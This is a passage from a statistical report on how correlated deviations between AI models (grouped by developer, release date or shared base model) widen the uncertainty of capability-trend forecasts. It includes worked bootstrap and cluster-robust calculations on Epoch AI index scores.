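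Once the trend's expected growth between releases is subtracted, the correlation between successive changes is −0.56 for the thirteen reasoning models. This favours a fixed line but doesn't rule out a random walk, because there are only twelve changes and the standard error under a random walk is about 0.29. For the 17 record dates since GPT-4, the correlation is about 0.05, as expected under a random walk, mainly because they include GPT-4's long lead and the jump to reasoning models.

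Both results could arise if each score combines lasting shocks with temporary errors. Over 21 months, the temporary errors can be large enough to hide the lasting shocks as they accumulate. A fixed trend line may then give reasonable forecast intervals a few months ahead but much too narrow ones several years ahead, which is the range most milestone forecasts need.

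## Which resampling methods suit models grouped by developer and date?

An analyst can account for correlated deviations from the trend line by resampling whole groups of models, which preserves the correlations within each group, or by specifying a formula for the correlations and using it to fit the trend. Resampling needs many groups, and frontier AI has few. Of Epoch AI's thirteen reasoning models, OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. A formula works with any number of models, but the analyst has to supply values that can't be estimated from thirteen data points.

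### Redrawing whole developers

The cluster bootstrap is the ordinary bootstrap with developers in place of models:

1. Sort the models into clusters, one for each developer.
2. Draw as many developers as there are in the data, at random and with replacement.
3. Include all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn.
4. Fit a line to the resulting set and record its slope.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the slopes.

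Resampling whole developers keeps each developer's models together, so if every OpenAI model is a little above the trend, the interval reflects that. The analyst doesn't need to know how the models within a developer are related. But the method treats developers as unrelated, so the interval doesn't account for an advance that improves models across the whole industry.

Resampling three developers with replacement gives only 27 equally likely sequences of draws. Six of them contain each developer once and reproduce the original data exactly. Eight contain no OpenAI model, and one of those eight consists of Claude Fable 5 repeated three times, which doesn't determine a slope. The resampled datasets range from three entries to thirty. The bootstrap can produce at most nine different slopes, however many rounds the analyst runs, so the middle 95% of the slopes is of little use as a confidence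 interval.

Redrawing developers can also remove the early years from the data. OpenAI made all three pre-2023 models in METR's trend, so every round that omits OpenAI begins in 2023 or later. OpenAI is omitted from a quarter of rounds with two developers, 30% with three and 35% with ten. Redrawing single models removes all three early models in about 3% of rounds. A developer-level interval for the trend since 2019 therefore mixes slopes from two different periods.

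Redrawing release dates avoids most of this. The 23 record-setters since GPT-4 were released on 17 dates, with one or two models on each, so the resampled datasets have similar sizes and rarely miss a whole period. This method keeps GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro together but treats GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, released two months apart, as unrelated. It is also sensitive to single outliers such as GPT-4, which has a large effect on the slope and is missing from about 36% of rounds. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) repeat Cameron and Miller's sensible advice to plot the bootstrap results. If the distribution of the results has more than one peak, it probably doesn't approximate the true distribution well.

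### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists more often use a formula that needs no resampling. For the slope of a trend, the calculation is:

1. Fit the line and calculate the residuals ê.
2. Multiply each residual by the distance between the model's release date and the average date.
3. Add up these products within each developer, which gives one total per developer.
4. Square the totals, add them up and scale the result.

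With n models and G developers, the usual version is

$$SE(b)^2 = \frac{G(n-1)}{(G-1)(n-2)} \cdot \frac{\sum_{g}\left[\sum_{i \in g} (t_i - \bar t)\,\hat e_i\right]^2}{\left[\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2\right]^2}.$$

Because the formula adds the products within a developer before squaring, it includes every pair of models from the same developer. It allows any correlation within a cluster but assumes none between clusters. Analysts then usually base the interval on the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. The 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate for three developers and 2.1 for 17 release dates.

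The formula works well when there are many clusters of similar size. MacKinnon and colleagues report that it can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Some of the worst cases have one cluster much larger than the rest. In simulations with half the sample in a single cluster, a test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one nearly 50% of the time as the number of clusters rose to 201. Studies of American corporate law have this problem because about half of US companies are incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI accounts for an even larger share of the thirteen reasoning models, at 77%.

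A dominant developer makes the standard error unreliable because the line is fitted mostly to its own models. Least squares makes the products in step 2 add up to zero over all thirteen models. OpenAI's total is therefore minus the total for the other three models, however large OpenAI's true shared error was. If OpenAI had made all thirteen, its total would be zero and so would the standard error.

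For Epoch's thirteen models, the formula gives a standard error of 0.21 points a year, a third of the textbook figure of 0.63. The smaller figure doesn't make the trend more certain, because even if the thirteen models were independent, the formula's variance estimate would average only about 60% of the correct variance on these release dates. The estimate would also vary widely around that average, because it is calculated from only three totals.

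Some economists calculate an effective number of clusters as a warning sign. MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes*, describe a version that depends on cluster sizes, the regressors (here, release dates) and an assumed correlation within clusters. For the thirteen models, this number is between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on the assumed correlation. If it were 2, the t distribution would have one degree of freedom, and the interval would extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

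Grouping by release date doesn't help with the thirteen models because no two share a date, so the formula allows only for some models having larger errors than others. Two-way clustering groups by developer and date at once. It adds the variance calculated by developer to the variance calculated by date, then subtracts the variance for groups that share both, so that no pair counts twice. In principle it suits the 23 record-setters, because GPT-5.3 Codex shares a developer with other OpenAI models and a release date with Claude Opus 4.6. But the developer variance is still calculated from three totals, and the subtraction can produce a negative variance.

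### Flipping the signs of residuals

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, looked for a better method for datasets with five to thirty clusters, where standard tests produce too many false positives. Their wild cluster bootstrap keeps every model and every release date in place and changes only the residuals. To find an interval for a slope:

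1. Pick a candidate slope, fit the best line with exactly that slope, and calculate the residuals.
2. Calculate how many cluster-robust standard errors separate the candidate from the ordinary least-squares slope. Call this t.
3. For each developer, toss a coin. On heads, keep all its residuals as they are, and on tails, reverse all their signs.
4. Add the residuals back to the line from step 1, refit without fixing the slope, and calculate t again for the new data.
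5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which t is larger in size than it was in step 2.
6. Try other candidate slopes. The 95% interval contains those with a p-value above 5%.

If three consecutive OpenAI residuals are positive, they still share a sign in every bootstrap round, so the bootstrap preserves the pattern within each developer. No model drops out, so every round covers the early years and has the same unequal cluster sizes as the data. Cluster-robust standard errors are often too small with few clusters, but the bootstrap calculates its t-statistics with the same kind of standard error, so much of the error affects both the observed t-statistic and the bootstrap ones it is compared with.

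MacKinnon and Webb simulated 2,000 observations in 50 clusters with sizes proportional to the populations of US states. Cluster-robust tests at the 5% level gave false positives up to 10.7% of the time, while the wild bootstrap's false positive rate never exceeded 5.3%. Their *Online Appendix* (2019) reports that an algebraic error in their programs affected the published paper, so these figures may be off. The 2022 guide still cites the paper as evidence that unequal clusters make cluster-robust tests less reliable and that the wild bootstrap usually does better.

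With three developers, the coin tosses have only eight possible outcomes. Reversing all three tosses leaves the size of t unchanged, so the outcomes form four pairs, one of which contains the original residuals and their reverse. The p-value can therefore only be 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, which makes a test at the 5% level impossible. MacKinnon and Webb advise against coin tosses with fewer than about 12 clusters. Webb proposed multiplying each cluster's residuals by one of six values instead of two, which raises the number of outcomes for three developers from 8 to 216. The p-value can then take more values, but it still comes from three groups of residuals, and ten of the thirteen models are in one of them.

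A second weakness affects comparisons between groups. If an analyst tests whether Anthropic's models are above the industry trend, only one cluster has the feature of interest, and the fit forces that cluster's residuals to sum to zero. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the cluster-robust standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild bootstrap errs in the opposite direction and almost never detects a difference, even when one exists.

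They advise particular caution when one side of a comparison has six or fewer clusters. Tests of whether progress sped up with reasoning models fall in this range, because only five record-setting models came before the reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *The Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters*, suggest dividing each cluster into smaller groups and randomly flipping the signs of the residuals one group at a time. For AI, an analyst might draw one random sign for each generation of a developer's models. But the method needs clusters of similar size, so it doesn't suit clusters of ten, two and one.

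### Resampling stretches of time

Block methods ignore developers and keep neighbouring releases together. The statistician Hans Künsch proposed the moving-block bootstrap in 1989. Applied to a trend, it works as follows:

1. Fit the line and put the residuals in order of release.
2. Choose a block length ℓ and list every run of ℓ consecutive residuals. Thirteen models have 11 overlapping blocks of three.
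3. Draw blocks at random with replacement and join them until there are as many residuals as models, cutting off any surplus.
4. Add these residuals to the fitted line at the original release dates and refit.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the slopes.

The analyst resamples blocks of residuals instead of scores because scores rise over time, and moving a block of 2026 scores to 2024 would destroy the trend. Each block keeps its models in release order, regardless of developer, so the method can capture an industry-wide advance that clustering by developer would miss.

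Block resampling preserves the correlation between two models only when they fall in the same block. For models k releases apart, this multiplies the correlation by 1 − k/ℓ on average, where ℓ is the block length. In a long series where the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, the variance of the average is 3 times what it would be if the models were independent. Blocks of three reproduce a factor of only 1.8, and blocks of six reproduce 2.3. Longer blocks keep more of the dependence, but there are fewer of them to draw from. Thirteen models give only eight blocks of six, most of which overlap heavily, and two blocks nearly fill a resample.

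For correlations that fade in this way, theory for long series gives a block length that balances the two problems:

$$\ell = \left[\frac{6r^2 n}{(1-r^2)^2}\right]^{1/3},$$

where r is the correlation between neighbours. For thirteen models, the formula gives about three if r is 0.5 and about seven if r is 0.8. In practice, analysts estimate r from the residuals. The estimate for Epoch's thirteen models is 0.02, which gives a length below one and so leads back to redrawing single residuals. As the previous section explained, an estimate that low is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The block bootstrap has the same blind spot however long the blocks are, because it can only reshuffle dependence that is visible in the residuals.

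*The stationary bootstrap* (1994), by Politis and Romano, changes how the blocks are drawn. With fixed blocks, the joins always fall at the same places, and the first and last residuals appear in fewer blocks than those in the middle. As a result, the resampled series doesn't behave the same way throughout, even if the original did. Random block lengths fix this. In the form set out by Nordman (2009), applied to residuals, the steps are:

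1. Arrange the residuals in a circle, so that the first follows the last.
2. Choose an average block length ℓ, and start at a random point on the circle.
3. With probability 1 − 1/ℓ, take the next residual on the circle. Otherwise, jump to a new random point.
4. Continue until there are as many residuals as models, then add them to the line and refit as before.

The analyst still has to choose ℓ. *Theoretical comparisons of block bootstrap methods* (1999) found that overlapping blocks are better than non-overlapping ones, and that random lengths typically give a larger mean-squared error than fixed lengths. Joining the series into a circle also creates a false pair by placing the first model right after the last. For the thirteen reasoning models, o1-mini follows Claude Fable 5, although they came out 21 months apart. One false pair would matter little among a thousand daily temperatures,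 but here it is one of thirteen pairs.

Both methods count releases instead of days. Three consecutive models in Epoch's fit can span 65 days (GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro) or 200 (o1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro). When the bootstrap moves a block from the crowded part of the series to the sparse part, it spreads a two-month correlation over half a year. A daily series of the highest score so far has equal time steps, but most of its values are repeats, so a block must cover several months to contain more than one or two models.

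### Leaving out one developer

With only three developers, it is simpler to look at what each one contributes:

1. Remove all of one developer's models.
2. Go back to the full list of releases and apply the record-setting rule again.
3. Refit the line and record the slope or the milestone date.
4. Put the developer back and repeat for each of the others.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. Removing OpenAI's models from the thirteen without replacing them leaves two Gemini models and Claude Fable 5. But without OpenAI, models it had beaten would have set records. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored above Gemini 3 Pro and is missing from the fit only because GPT-5.3 Codex narrowly beat it. Applying the rule again adds these models, so the trend for the rest of the industry has more than three points.

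The results show how much the trend depends on each developer. Their range is not a confidence interval, since three slopes that happen to agree may all be wrong in the same direction. A standard error does follow from them if developers are independent:

$$SE(b)^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g \left(b_{(g)} - b\right)^2,$$

where b₍g₎ is the slope without developer g, fitted to the original list with that developer's models removed and no others added. This is the jackknife, and MacKinnon and colleagues point out that it is also a version of the cluster-robust standard error. In simulations, it is usually the most reliable version. When a dominant developer is left out, the line no longer bends towards that developer's models, so their shared error becomes visible. It is still an estimate of a variance from three numbers.

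Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, uses the same idea to test how well a model's score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified predicts its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The data cover 34 models from ten developers. For each of the four developers with at least three models, Amin fitted a line to the other developers' models and used it to predict that developer's GPQA Diamond scores. The average error was 6.5 percentage points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic.

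The average of these four figures is 9.2 points. The residuals in the full fit have a root mean square of 8.2 points, or an average error of about 6.5 if they are normally distributed. Predicting an unseen developer is therefore noticeably harder than fitting known ones, as expected if developers have their own strengths. Amin reports the result as 9.2 ± 2.4, but the 2.4 is the standard deviation across the four developers. If the four were a random sample of developers, a 95% interval for the average error would be about 9.2 ± 4.4. The test also compares two benchmarks instead of following capability over time, so it doesn't directly show how much a capability trend would change.

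### Giving each developer its own line

The remaining methods replace resampling with an explicit description of how models are related. A mixed-effects fit gives each developer j its own level and its own rate of progress:

$$y_{ij} = (a + A_j) + (b + B_j)(t_{ij} - \bar t) + e_{ij}.$$

The fit treats the A's and B's as random draws with an average of zero. A developer that is always three points above the trend has an A of 3, and one that improves two points a year faster than the industry has a B of 2. To carry out the fit:

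1. Estimate how widely the A's and B's vary between developers, or assume a value.
2. Calculate the correlation that this variation implies for every pair of models.
3. Fit the common line with weights that allow for these correlations, and calculate the standard error of b.

This covers the case that Moulton's formula omits, in which a developer's lead grows over time. It can also change the estimate itself, because when developers' rates vary widely, the fit weights developers more equally. Two Gemini models can then count for almost as much as ten OpenAI models.

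The data can't supply the spread of the B's. Epoch's fit includes only one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which isn't enough to estimate a rate for Anthropic. Even if an analyst knew the exact rates of three developers, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of rates in general would run from about half to six times the observed value. The usual software will often estimate the spread as zero, and if the levels have no spread either, the result is the textbook standard error again. An analyst with three developers has to assume a value for the spread and show the results for several others.

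Amin's paper illustrates how unstable slopes are when fitted separately for each developer. It reports that Google's models gain 1.15 points on GPQA Diamond for each point on SWE-bench, while DeepSeek's gain only 0.23. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash leaves four Google models in the paper's table and halves Google's slope to 0.57.

Studies of scaling laws, which relate capability to training compute, can include many more model families because they aren't limited to record-setters. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models and allowed families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A frontier trend would need a similar number of families to estimate differences between developers, but only three have set an ECI record since GPT-4.

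Developers are also not random draws from a population. OpenAI appears ten times because it kept setting records. When forecasting the frontier, it may make more sense to ask how fast the leader will improve than how fast the average developer will.

### Letting correlation fade with time

Another option is to assume that the correlation between two models depends on the number of days between their releases, as in the formula from the section on effective sample size. Geographers do the same with distance when they analyse rainfall or house prices. The steps are:

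1. Choose how long a shared deviation takes to fade by half, and what share of each model's deviation is specific to that model.
2. Calculate the correlation for every pair of models from their release dates.
3. Fit the line using these correlations and calculate the standard error.
4. Repeat with shorter and longer half-lives.

This method handles uneven gaps directly, keeps every model and needs no clusters. It suits temporary deviations from the trend, such as those caused by a training method that spreads through the industry and then stops mattering. But with only thirteen residuals, an analyst can hardly distinguish a half-life of one month from one of six. If a deviation lasts longer than the period the data cover, it becomes part of the fitted line and the residuals won't show it. The method also assumes that deviations fade. If they are permanent, the scores follow a random walk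 with drift, and the method understates the uncertainty of long-range forecasts.

An analyst can combine fading correlation with developer effects by adding their covariances. The combined fit has at least six unknown values besides the line itself: the spread of developers' levels, the spread of their rates, the correlation between a developer's level and rate, the size of the fading covariance, its half-life, and the scatter of individual models. Most of these have to come from judgement or other data.

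### Regression on a family tree

Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein described an extreme case in which 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits could appear strongly related across the 40 species because the groups differ in both, although the evidence amounts to little more than one comparison between the groups. Forty AI models built on two base models would raise the same problem.

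Felsenstein's solution was to compare relatives with each other. He assumed that traits drift at random along each branch of the family tree, so that the expected squared difference between two species grows with the length of the branches separating them. For AI models, the method would be:

1. Draw the family tree and give each branch a length v that represents how much change it allows.
2. Take two models that are each other's closest relatives, and calculate the differences in their scores and release dates.
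3. Divide both differences by √(v₁ + v₂), so that distant relatives, which are expected to differ more, don't dominate.
4. Replace the pair with an estimated ancestor, using an average that favours the model on the shorter branch. Lengthen the ancestor's branch by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) because its values are uncertain.
5. Repeat until one ancestor is left. Thirteen models give twelve pairs of differences.
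6. Fit a line through the origin to the twelve score differences and date differences. Its slope is the trend.

If the tree and the random-drift assumption are right, the twelve differences are independent, and ordinary formulas apply. Comparing two variants released on the same day adds nothing to the slope because their dates don't differ, but the two variants still help to estimate their common ancestor. If every model descends from the one before it and branch lengths are measured in days, the method is identical to fitting a random walk with drift.

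The main obstacle is constructing the tree. Developers rarely disclose which closed models share a base model. An analyst could infer the tree from similar outputs, as PhyloLM does, but similar outputs may also result from similar training data. Even with full disclosure, a tree allows each model only one parent, so it can't represent a model distilled from a rival, which has two, or the spread of reasoning training across companies whose models share no ancestor. The analyst would also have to assume the branch lengths, since a few months of further training may change a model more than a new pretraining run.

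### Matching the method to the dependence

In the table below, the figures of 20 and 12 clusters come from the econometric guidance above. The other minimums are rough rules of thumb.

| Type of dependence | Suitable method | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| Same release day | Cluster-robust standard errors or wild cluster bootstrap, by date | About 20 dates (12 for the wild bootstrap) with similar numbers of models |
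| Same developer, any pattern | Wild cluster bootstrap, by developer | About 12 developers of similar size |
| Heavy reliance on one developer | Leaving out one developer at a time | Two developers, with at least three models left after each removal |
| Developers with their own levels and rates | Mixed-effects fit | Five or more developers with several models each, or an assumed spread |
| Nearby releases at roughly equal intervals | Moving-block or stationary bootstrap | About ten times as many releases as one block contains |
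| Nearby releases at uneven intervals | Correlation that fades with time | A dozen models if the half-life is assumed, and many more to estimate it |
| Shared base models | Regression on a family tree | A documented tree with assumed branch lengths |

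## How much does dependence widen the interval on a real trend?

How much the interval widens depends heavily on the kind of dependence. Epoch AI's index has 18 record-setting models from September 2024 to April 2026. When their trend is extended to a score of 175, the 95% interval for the date of reaching that score is about 3.5 months wide if the models are independent. It is about 5 months wide if models released on the same day share the same deviation from the trend, and about 11 months wide if scores follow a random walk. These widths include only the uncertainty in the slope.

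The calculations in this section are original to this report and use scores published by Epoch AI. The target of 175 is illustrative. It is about 14 points above the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the last of the 18 models, a gap of roughly a year of progress.

### The fitted line

The 18 models start with o1-preview and o1-mini because Epoch AI found a break in the trend when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI made 15 of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Unlike the list used for the 13-model fit in earlier sections, this one includes both models when two record-setters came out on the same day, and it uses the July 2026 edition of the index.

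| Release | Scores | Line | Residuals | Pull on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | 135.9, 136.6 | 137.6 | −1.7, −1.0 | +2.54 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.1 | +1.6 | −1.11 |
| 25 Mar 2025 (Google DeepMind) | 144.9 | 144.7 | +0.2 | −0.08 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | 146.5, 147.1 | 145.5 | +1.0, +1.6 | −0.94 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | 148.0 | 147.6 | +0.4 | −0.10 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 149.7 | +0.3 | −0.02 |
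| 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | 151.9 | −1.4 | −0.15 |
| 18 Nov 2025 (Google DeepMind) | 153.4 | 153.5 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | 153.8, 154.7 | 154.3 | −0.5, +0.4 | −0.05 |
| 5 Feb 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 155.6, 155.9 | 156.4 | −0.8, −0.5 | −0.57 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | 156.2, 157.9 | 157.4 | −1.2, +0.5 | −0.40 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | 158.6, 161.3 | 159.2 | −0.6, +2.1 | +0.91 |

The last column multiplies each date's total residual by its distance in years from the average release date, 29 August 2025. A positive value means the models on that date make the line steeper. The column sums to zero, apart from rounding, as it must for any least-squares line.

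The slope is 13.5 points a year. The typical residual is 1.11 points and the spread of the release dates is 2.20 years, so the textbook standard error is

$$\frac{1.11}{2.20} = 0.51.$$

With 18 models, a 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors either side, from 12.4 to 14.5 points a year.

### Models released on the same day

The cluster-robust formula replaces the typical residual with the pulls in the table. Squaring the twelve pulls and adding them gives 9.93. The formula's correction for having few clusters is 1.159, and the square of the 2.20-year spread is 4.82:

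$$\frac{\sqrt{1.159 \times 9.93}}{4.82} = 0.70.$$

With twelve dates, the interval extends 2.20 standard errors either side, from 11.9 to 15.0 points a year.

Only part of the increase from 0.51 to 0.70 comes from dependence. The formula also drops the textbook assumption that every model's deviation has the same typical size, and some of the largest residuals here belong to models at the two ends of the period, where they affect the slope most. Treating each model as its own cluster isolates this effect and gives a standard error of 0.61. The remaining increase, from 0.61 to 0.70, comes from same-day pairs. The evidence that models in such pairs deviate from the trend in the same direction is fairly weak, since both models are on the same side of the line in only three of the six pairs.

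A simpler check is to keep only the higher scorer on each date. This leaves twelve models and gives a slope of 13.6 with a textbook standard error of 0.65, so the clustered figure is at least plausible.

The standard error may still be too small. The two models released on 12 September 2024 account for 65% of the sum of squares, and removing them lowers the slope from 13.5 to 12.4 points a year. A jackknife that leaves out one release date at a time gives a standard error of 1.10, mostly because of that day.

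### Why grouping by developer fails

Clustering by developer gives a standard error of just 0.15. The pulls add up to +0.45 for OpenAI, −0.10 for Google DeepMind and −0.35 for Anthropic, and the same formula gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{1.594 \times (0.45^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.35^2)}}{4.82} = 0.15.$$

OpenAI's total is small, as in the thirteen-model fit, because the line follows OpenAI's models closely. The pulls from its other models almost cancel the +2.54 from September 2024.

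The usual allowance for having only three clusters doesn't fix this. It extends the interval to 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimated slope, but the interval would then run from 12.8 to 14.1 points a year, which is still narrower than the interval for 18 independent models.

The jackknife by developer gives 0.80 instead of 0.15. Both calculations estimate the same quantity, so a fivefold difference is a good reason to trust neither. Most of the 0.80 comes from leaving out OpenAI, which leaves only three models, with a slope of 12.5.

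A better way to leave out OpenAI is to reapply the record-setting rule to the other developers' models. In the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data, twelve of these models would have set records between September 2024 and April 2026. Five are from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind, and one each from DeepSeek and xAI. Their scores rise by 15.2 points a year, faster than the full trend, because these developers started lower and adopted reasoning training later.

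The line through these twelve models reaches 175 in early June 2027, less than three weeks before the line through the original 18 does, so the central date for this target doesn't depend much on OpenAI. This agreement supports the estimate but doesn't give its standard error, because an advance that spread across the whole industry would affect both lines.

### Dependence between release dates

Clustering by date treats models released a few weeks apart as unrelated. A link between them would tend to raise the lag-one autocorrelation of the 18 residuals, which is about 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.24. Fitting a trend biases this estimate downward. For 18 evenly spaced models, its expected value is about −0.11 if deviations are independent and 0.28 if neighbours have a true correlation of 0.5. The observed value is within one standard error of both.

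The coefficient also depends on how models with the same release date are ordered. The calculation puts the lower scorer first, which gives 0.05. Putting the higher scorer first gives −0.15.

The data can't establish how strongly the models are correlated, so an analyst has to try an assumed value. Suppose two models released on the same day have a correlation of 0.5, and it halves with every 90 days between releases. The general variance formula, with the correction for residuals that are too small, then gives a standard error of 0.91. That much dependence would nearly double the textbook standard error, but the autocorrelation test would not clearly detect it.

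A random walk with drift is the more pessimistic case, because deviations never fade. For this calculation we keep the best score on each date, which leaves twelve scores and eleven changes. The score rises from 136.6 to 161.3 in 588 days, so the drift is 15.3 points a year.

The gaps between dates range from 22 to 98 days, and a longer gap allows larger shocks. Dividing each squared shock by the length of its gap puts them on the same footing. The shocks then have a standard deviation of 3.75 points over a year, and the standard error of the drift is

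$$\frac{3.75}{\sqrt{588/365.25}} = 3.0.$$

This is nearly six times the textbook figure. The eleven changes allow an interval from 8.8 to 21.9 points a year.

The drift depends only on the first and last scores, so starting with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini in September would lower it from 15.3 to 13.8.

After the drift is subtracted, successive changes have a correlation of −0.42. This is closer to the −0.5 expected on a fixed line than to the zero expected in a random walk, but with only eleven changes it is weak evidence for the fixed line.

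### From the slope to a date

The fitted line passes through the average date and average score, 150.5 on 29 August 2025, whatever its slope. The target of 175 is 24.5 points higher, so at 13.5 points a year the line reaches it 1.82 years later, on 24 June 2027. Dividing 24.5 by the lowest and highest slopes in an interval gives the number of years to the latest and earliest dates, respectively. The random walk starts from the last score, 161.3 on 23 April 2026, which is 13.7 points below the target.

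| Assumption | Standard error of the slope | Central date for 175 | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0.51 | 24 Jun 2027 | 6 May to 21 Aug 2027 | 3.5 months |
| Clustered by date | 0.70 | 24 Jun 2027 | 17 Apr to 19 Sep 2027 | 5 months |
| Assumed correlation that halves every 90 days | 0.91 | 24 Jun 2027 | 2 Apr to 13 Oct 2027 | 6.5 months |
| Clustered by date, jackknife | 1.10 | 24 Jun 2027 | 15 Mar to 17 Nov 2027 | 8 months |
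| Random walk with drift | 3.0 | 15 Mar 2027 | 7 Dec 2026 to 16 Nov 2027 | 11 months |

The random walk's central date is 101 days earlier. About 56 of those days are because GPT-5.5 Pro scored two points above the fitted line and the random walk treats that lead as permanent. The rest are due to the faster drift.

Errors in the slope matter more for distant targets because they accumulate every year. If the estimated slope is one point a year too high, the line is two points too high after two years. Each interval's width is proportional to the number of points between its starting point and the target. The three main intervals would be about 7, 10 and 32 months wide for a score of 200, and about 2, 3 and 3 months wide for a score of 165.

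The late side of each interval is longer because the waiting time is a distance divided by a slope. In the random walk, the central estimate of the wait is 10.7 months from April 2026. Adding 6.6 points a year to the drift shortens the wait by 3.2 months, while subtracting 6.6 lengthens it by 8.1. The two sides are more nearly equal when the interval for the slope is narrow, as it is for independent models, where the early side is 49 days and the late side is 58.

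These intervals leave out the scatter of individual models and the error in the line's average height. Including both widens the interval for independent models from 3.5 months to 5.6. Including future shocks widens the random walk's interval much more, to about 19 months, with its forecast band reaching 175 between October 2026 and May 2028. So when deviations are permanent, an interval based on the slope alone is far too narrow for a forecast.

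Published intervals for the slope are wider than the 95% interval that treats the 18 models as independent, which extends 8% either side of the estimate. Clustering by date widens that to 12%, and assuming a random walk widens it to 43%. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a growth rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18, or about 16% either side. Ho and colleagues estimated frontier growth of 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or roughly 20% either side. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the interval for 18 independent models looks too narrow.

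### How later models compare

Claude Fable 5 was the next model to set a record, in June 2026. It scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data, 1.5 points above the line fitted to the 18 earlier models. In early September, when the line was at 164.1, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 165 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, which are 0.9 and 2.9 points above the line.

Three models above the line aren't, on their own, strong evidence that progress has sped up. If they were independent and equally likely to be above or below the line, all three would be above it one time in eight. They are probably also related, since two come from Anthropic and the two September models came out within days of each other. If correlation were 1 for models released on the same day and halved with every 90 days between releases, the three would count as only about 1.3 independent observations of the average deviation.

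The three comparisons also use the same fitted line. If its slope is one point a year too low, all three models will appear 0.8 to 1.0 points too high, even if they have nothing else in common.

The record-setting rule also selects high scores. Epoch AI's September data include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026. Each scored about one point below the line and neither set a record, so they are not among the three later scores.

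The scores also change between editions of the index. In the July edition that supplied the 18 scores, Claude Fable 5 is at 161.0, exactly on the line, so its 1.5-point lead comes entirely from re-estimation. GPT-5.5 Pro's score has moved further, from 159 when first published, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, to 161.3 in July and 161.7 in September. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI edition to 153.4 and then 153.1.

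Revisions to the September scores are also large enough to matter. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, each a point lower than the scores above. With Lee's scores, Fable 5.1 is on the line and Astra is 1.9 points above it.

Small revisions to scores don't necessarily change the trend much. With September scores for the same 18 models, the slope rises from 13.5 to 13.7 points a year, and the line reaches 175 eight days earlier. Most individual changes are under half a point, and the increases and decreases partly cancel.

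A revision that moves many recent models together would have a larger effect. The ten models after GPT-5 all score above 150, the upper of the scale's two fixed points. If a new edition of the index stretched the scale above 150 by 10%, the slope would rise by 0.6 points a year, more than the textbook standard error. The fit would still be nearly straight, and its residuals would show little sign of the shared error. The index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. New benchmarks hard enough to separate the strongest models could stretch the upper part of the scale.

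A much larger deviation came in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which they described as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. On 11 November, the date of their newsletter, the line fitted to the 18 models was at 166.7, and it would not reach 174 until late May 2027.

For 11 November, a 95% prediction interval that treats the models as independent has an upper limit of 169.4, below the new score of 174. The corresponding random-walk interval extends to 177.0 and includes that score. Epoch AI's own 90% band ends at about 174. Epoch AI calculated this by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around the line.

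One score can't show whether Fable 5.2 is a temporary outlier, the result of a lasting advance or the start of a faster trend. The score may also be on a slightly different scale from the earlier 18, because Epoch AI has changed how it estimates the index and its uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A fair comparison would need scores for all 19 models from the same edition of the index, and later releases would show how much of the lead lasts.

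## Does agreement between benchmarks add independent evidence?

Fast growth on one benchmark could be a quirk of its questions. Similar growth on many benchmarks makes that explanation much less likely. But the benchmarks mostly test the same few dozen models, so if those models happened to be unusually strong or were released unusually close together, every benchmark would show fast growth.

### Similar growth in different domains

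METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so in July 2025 METR looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* takes public scores on nine benchmarks, estimates how long people need for the tasks, and fits the same kind of success curve as before.

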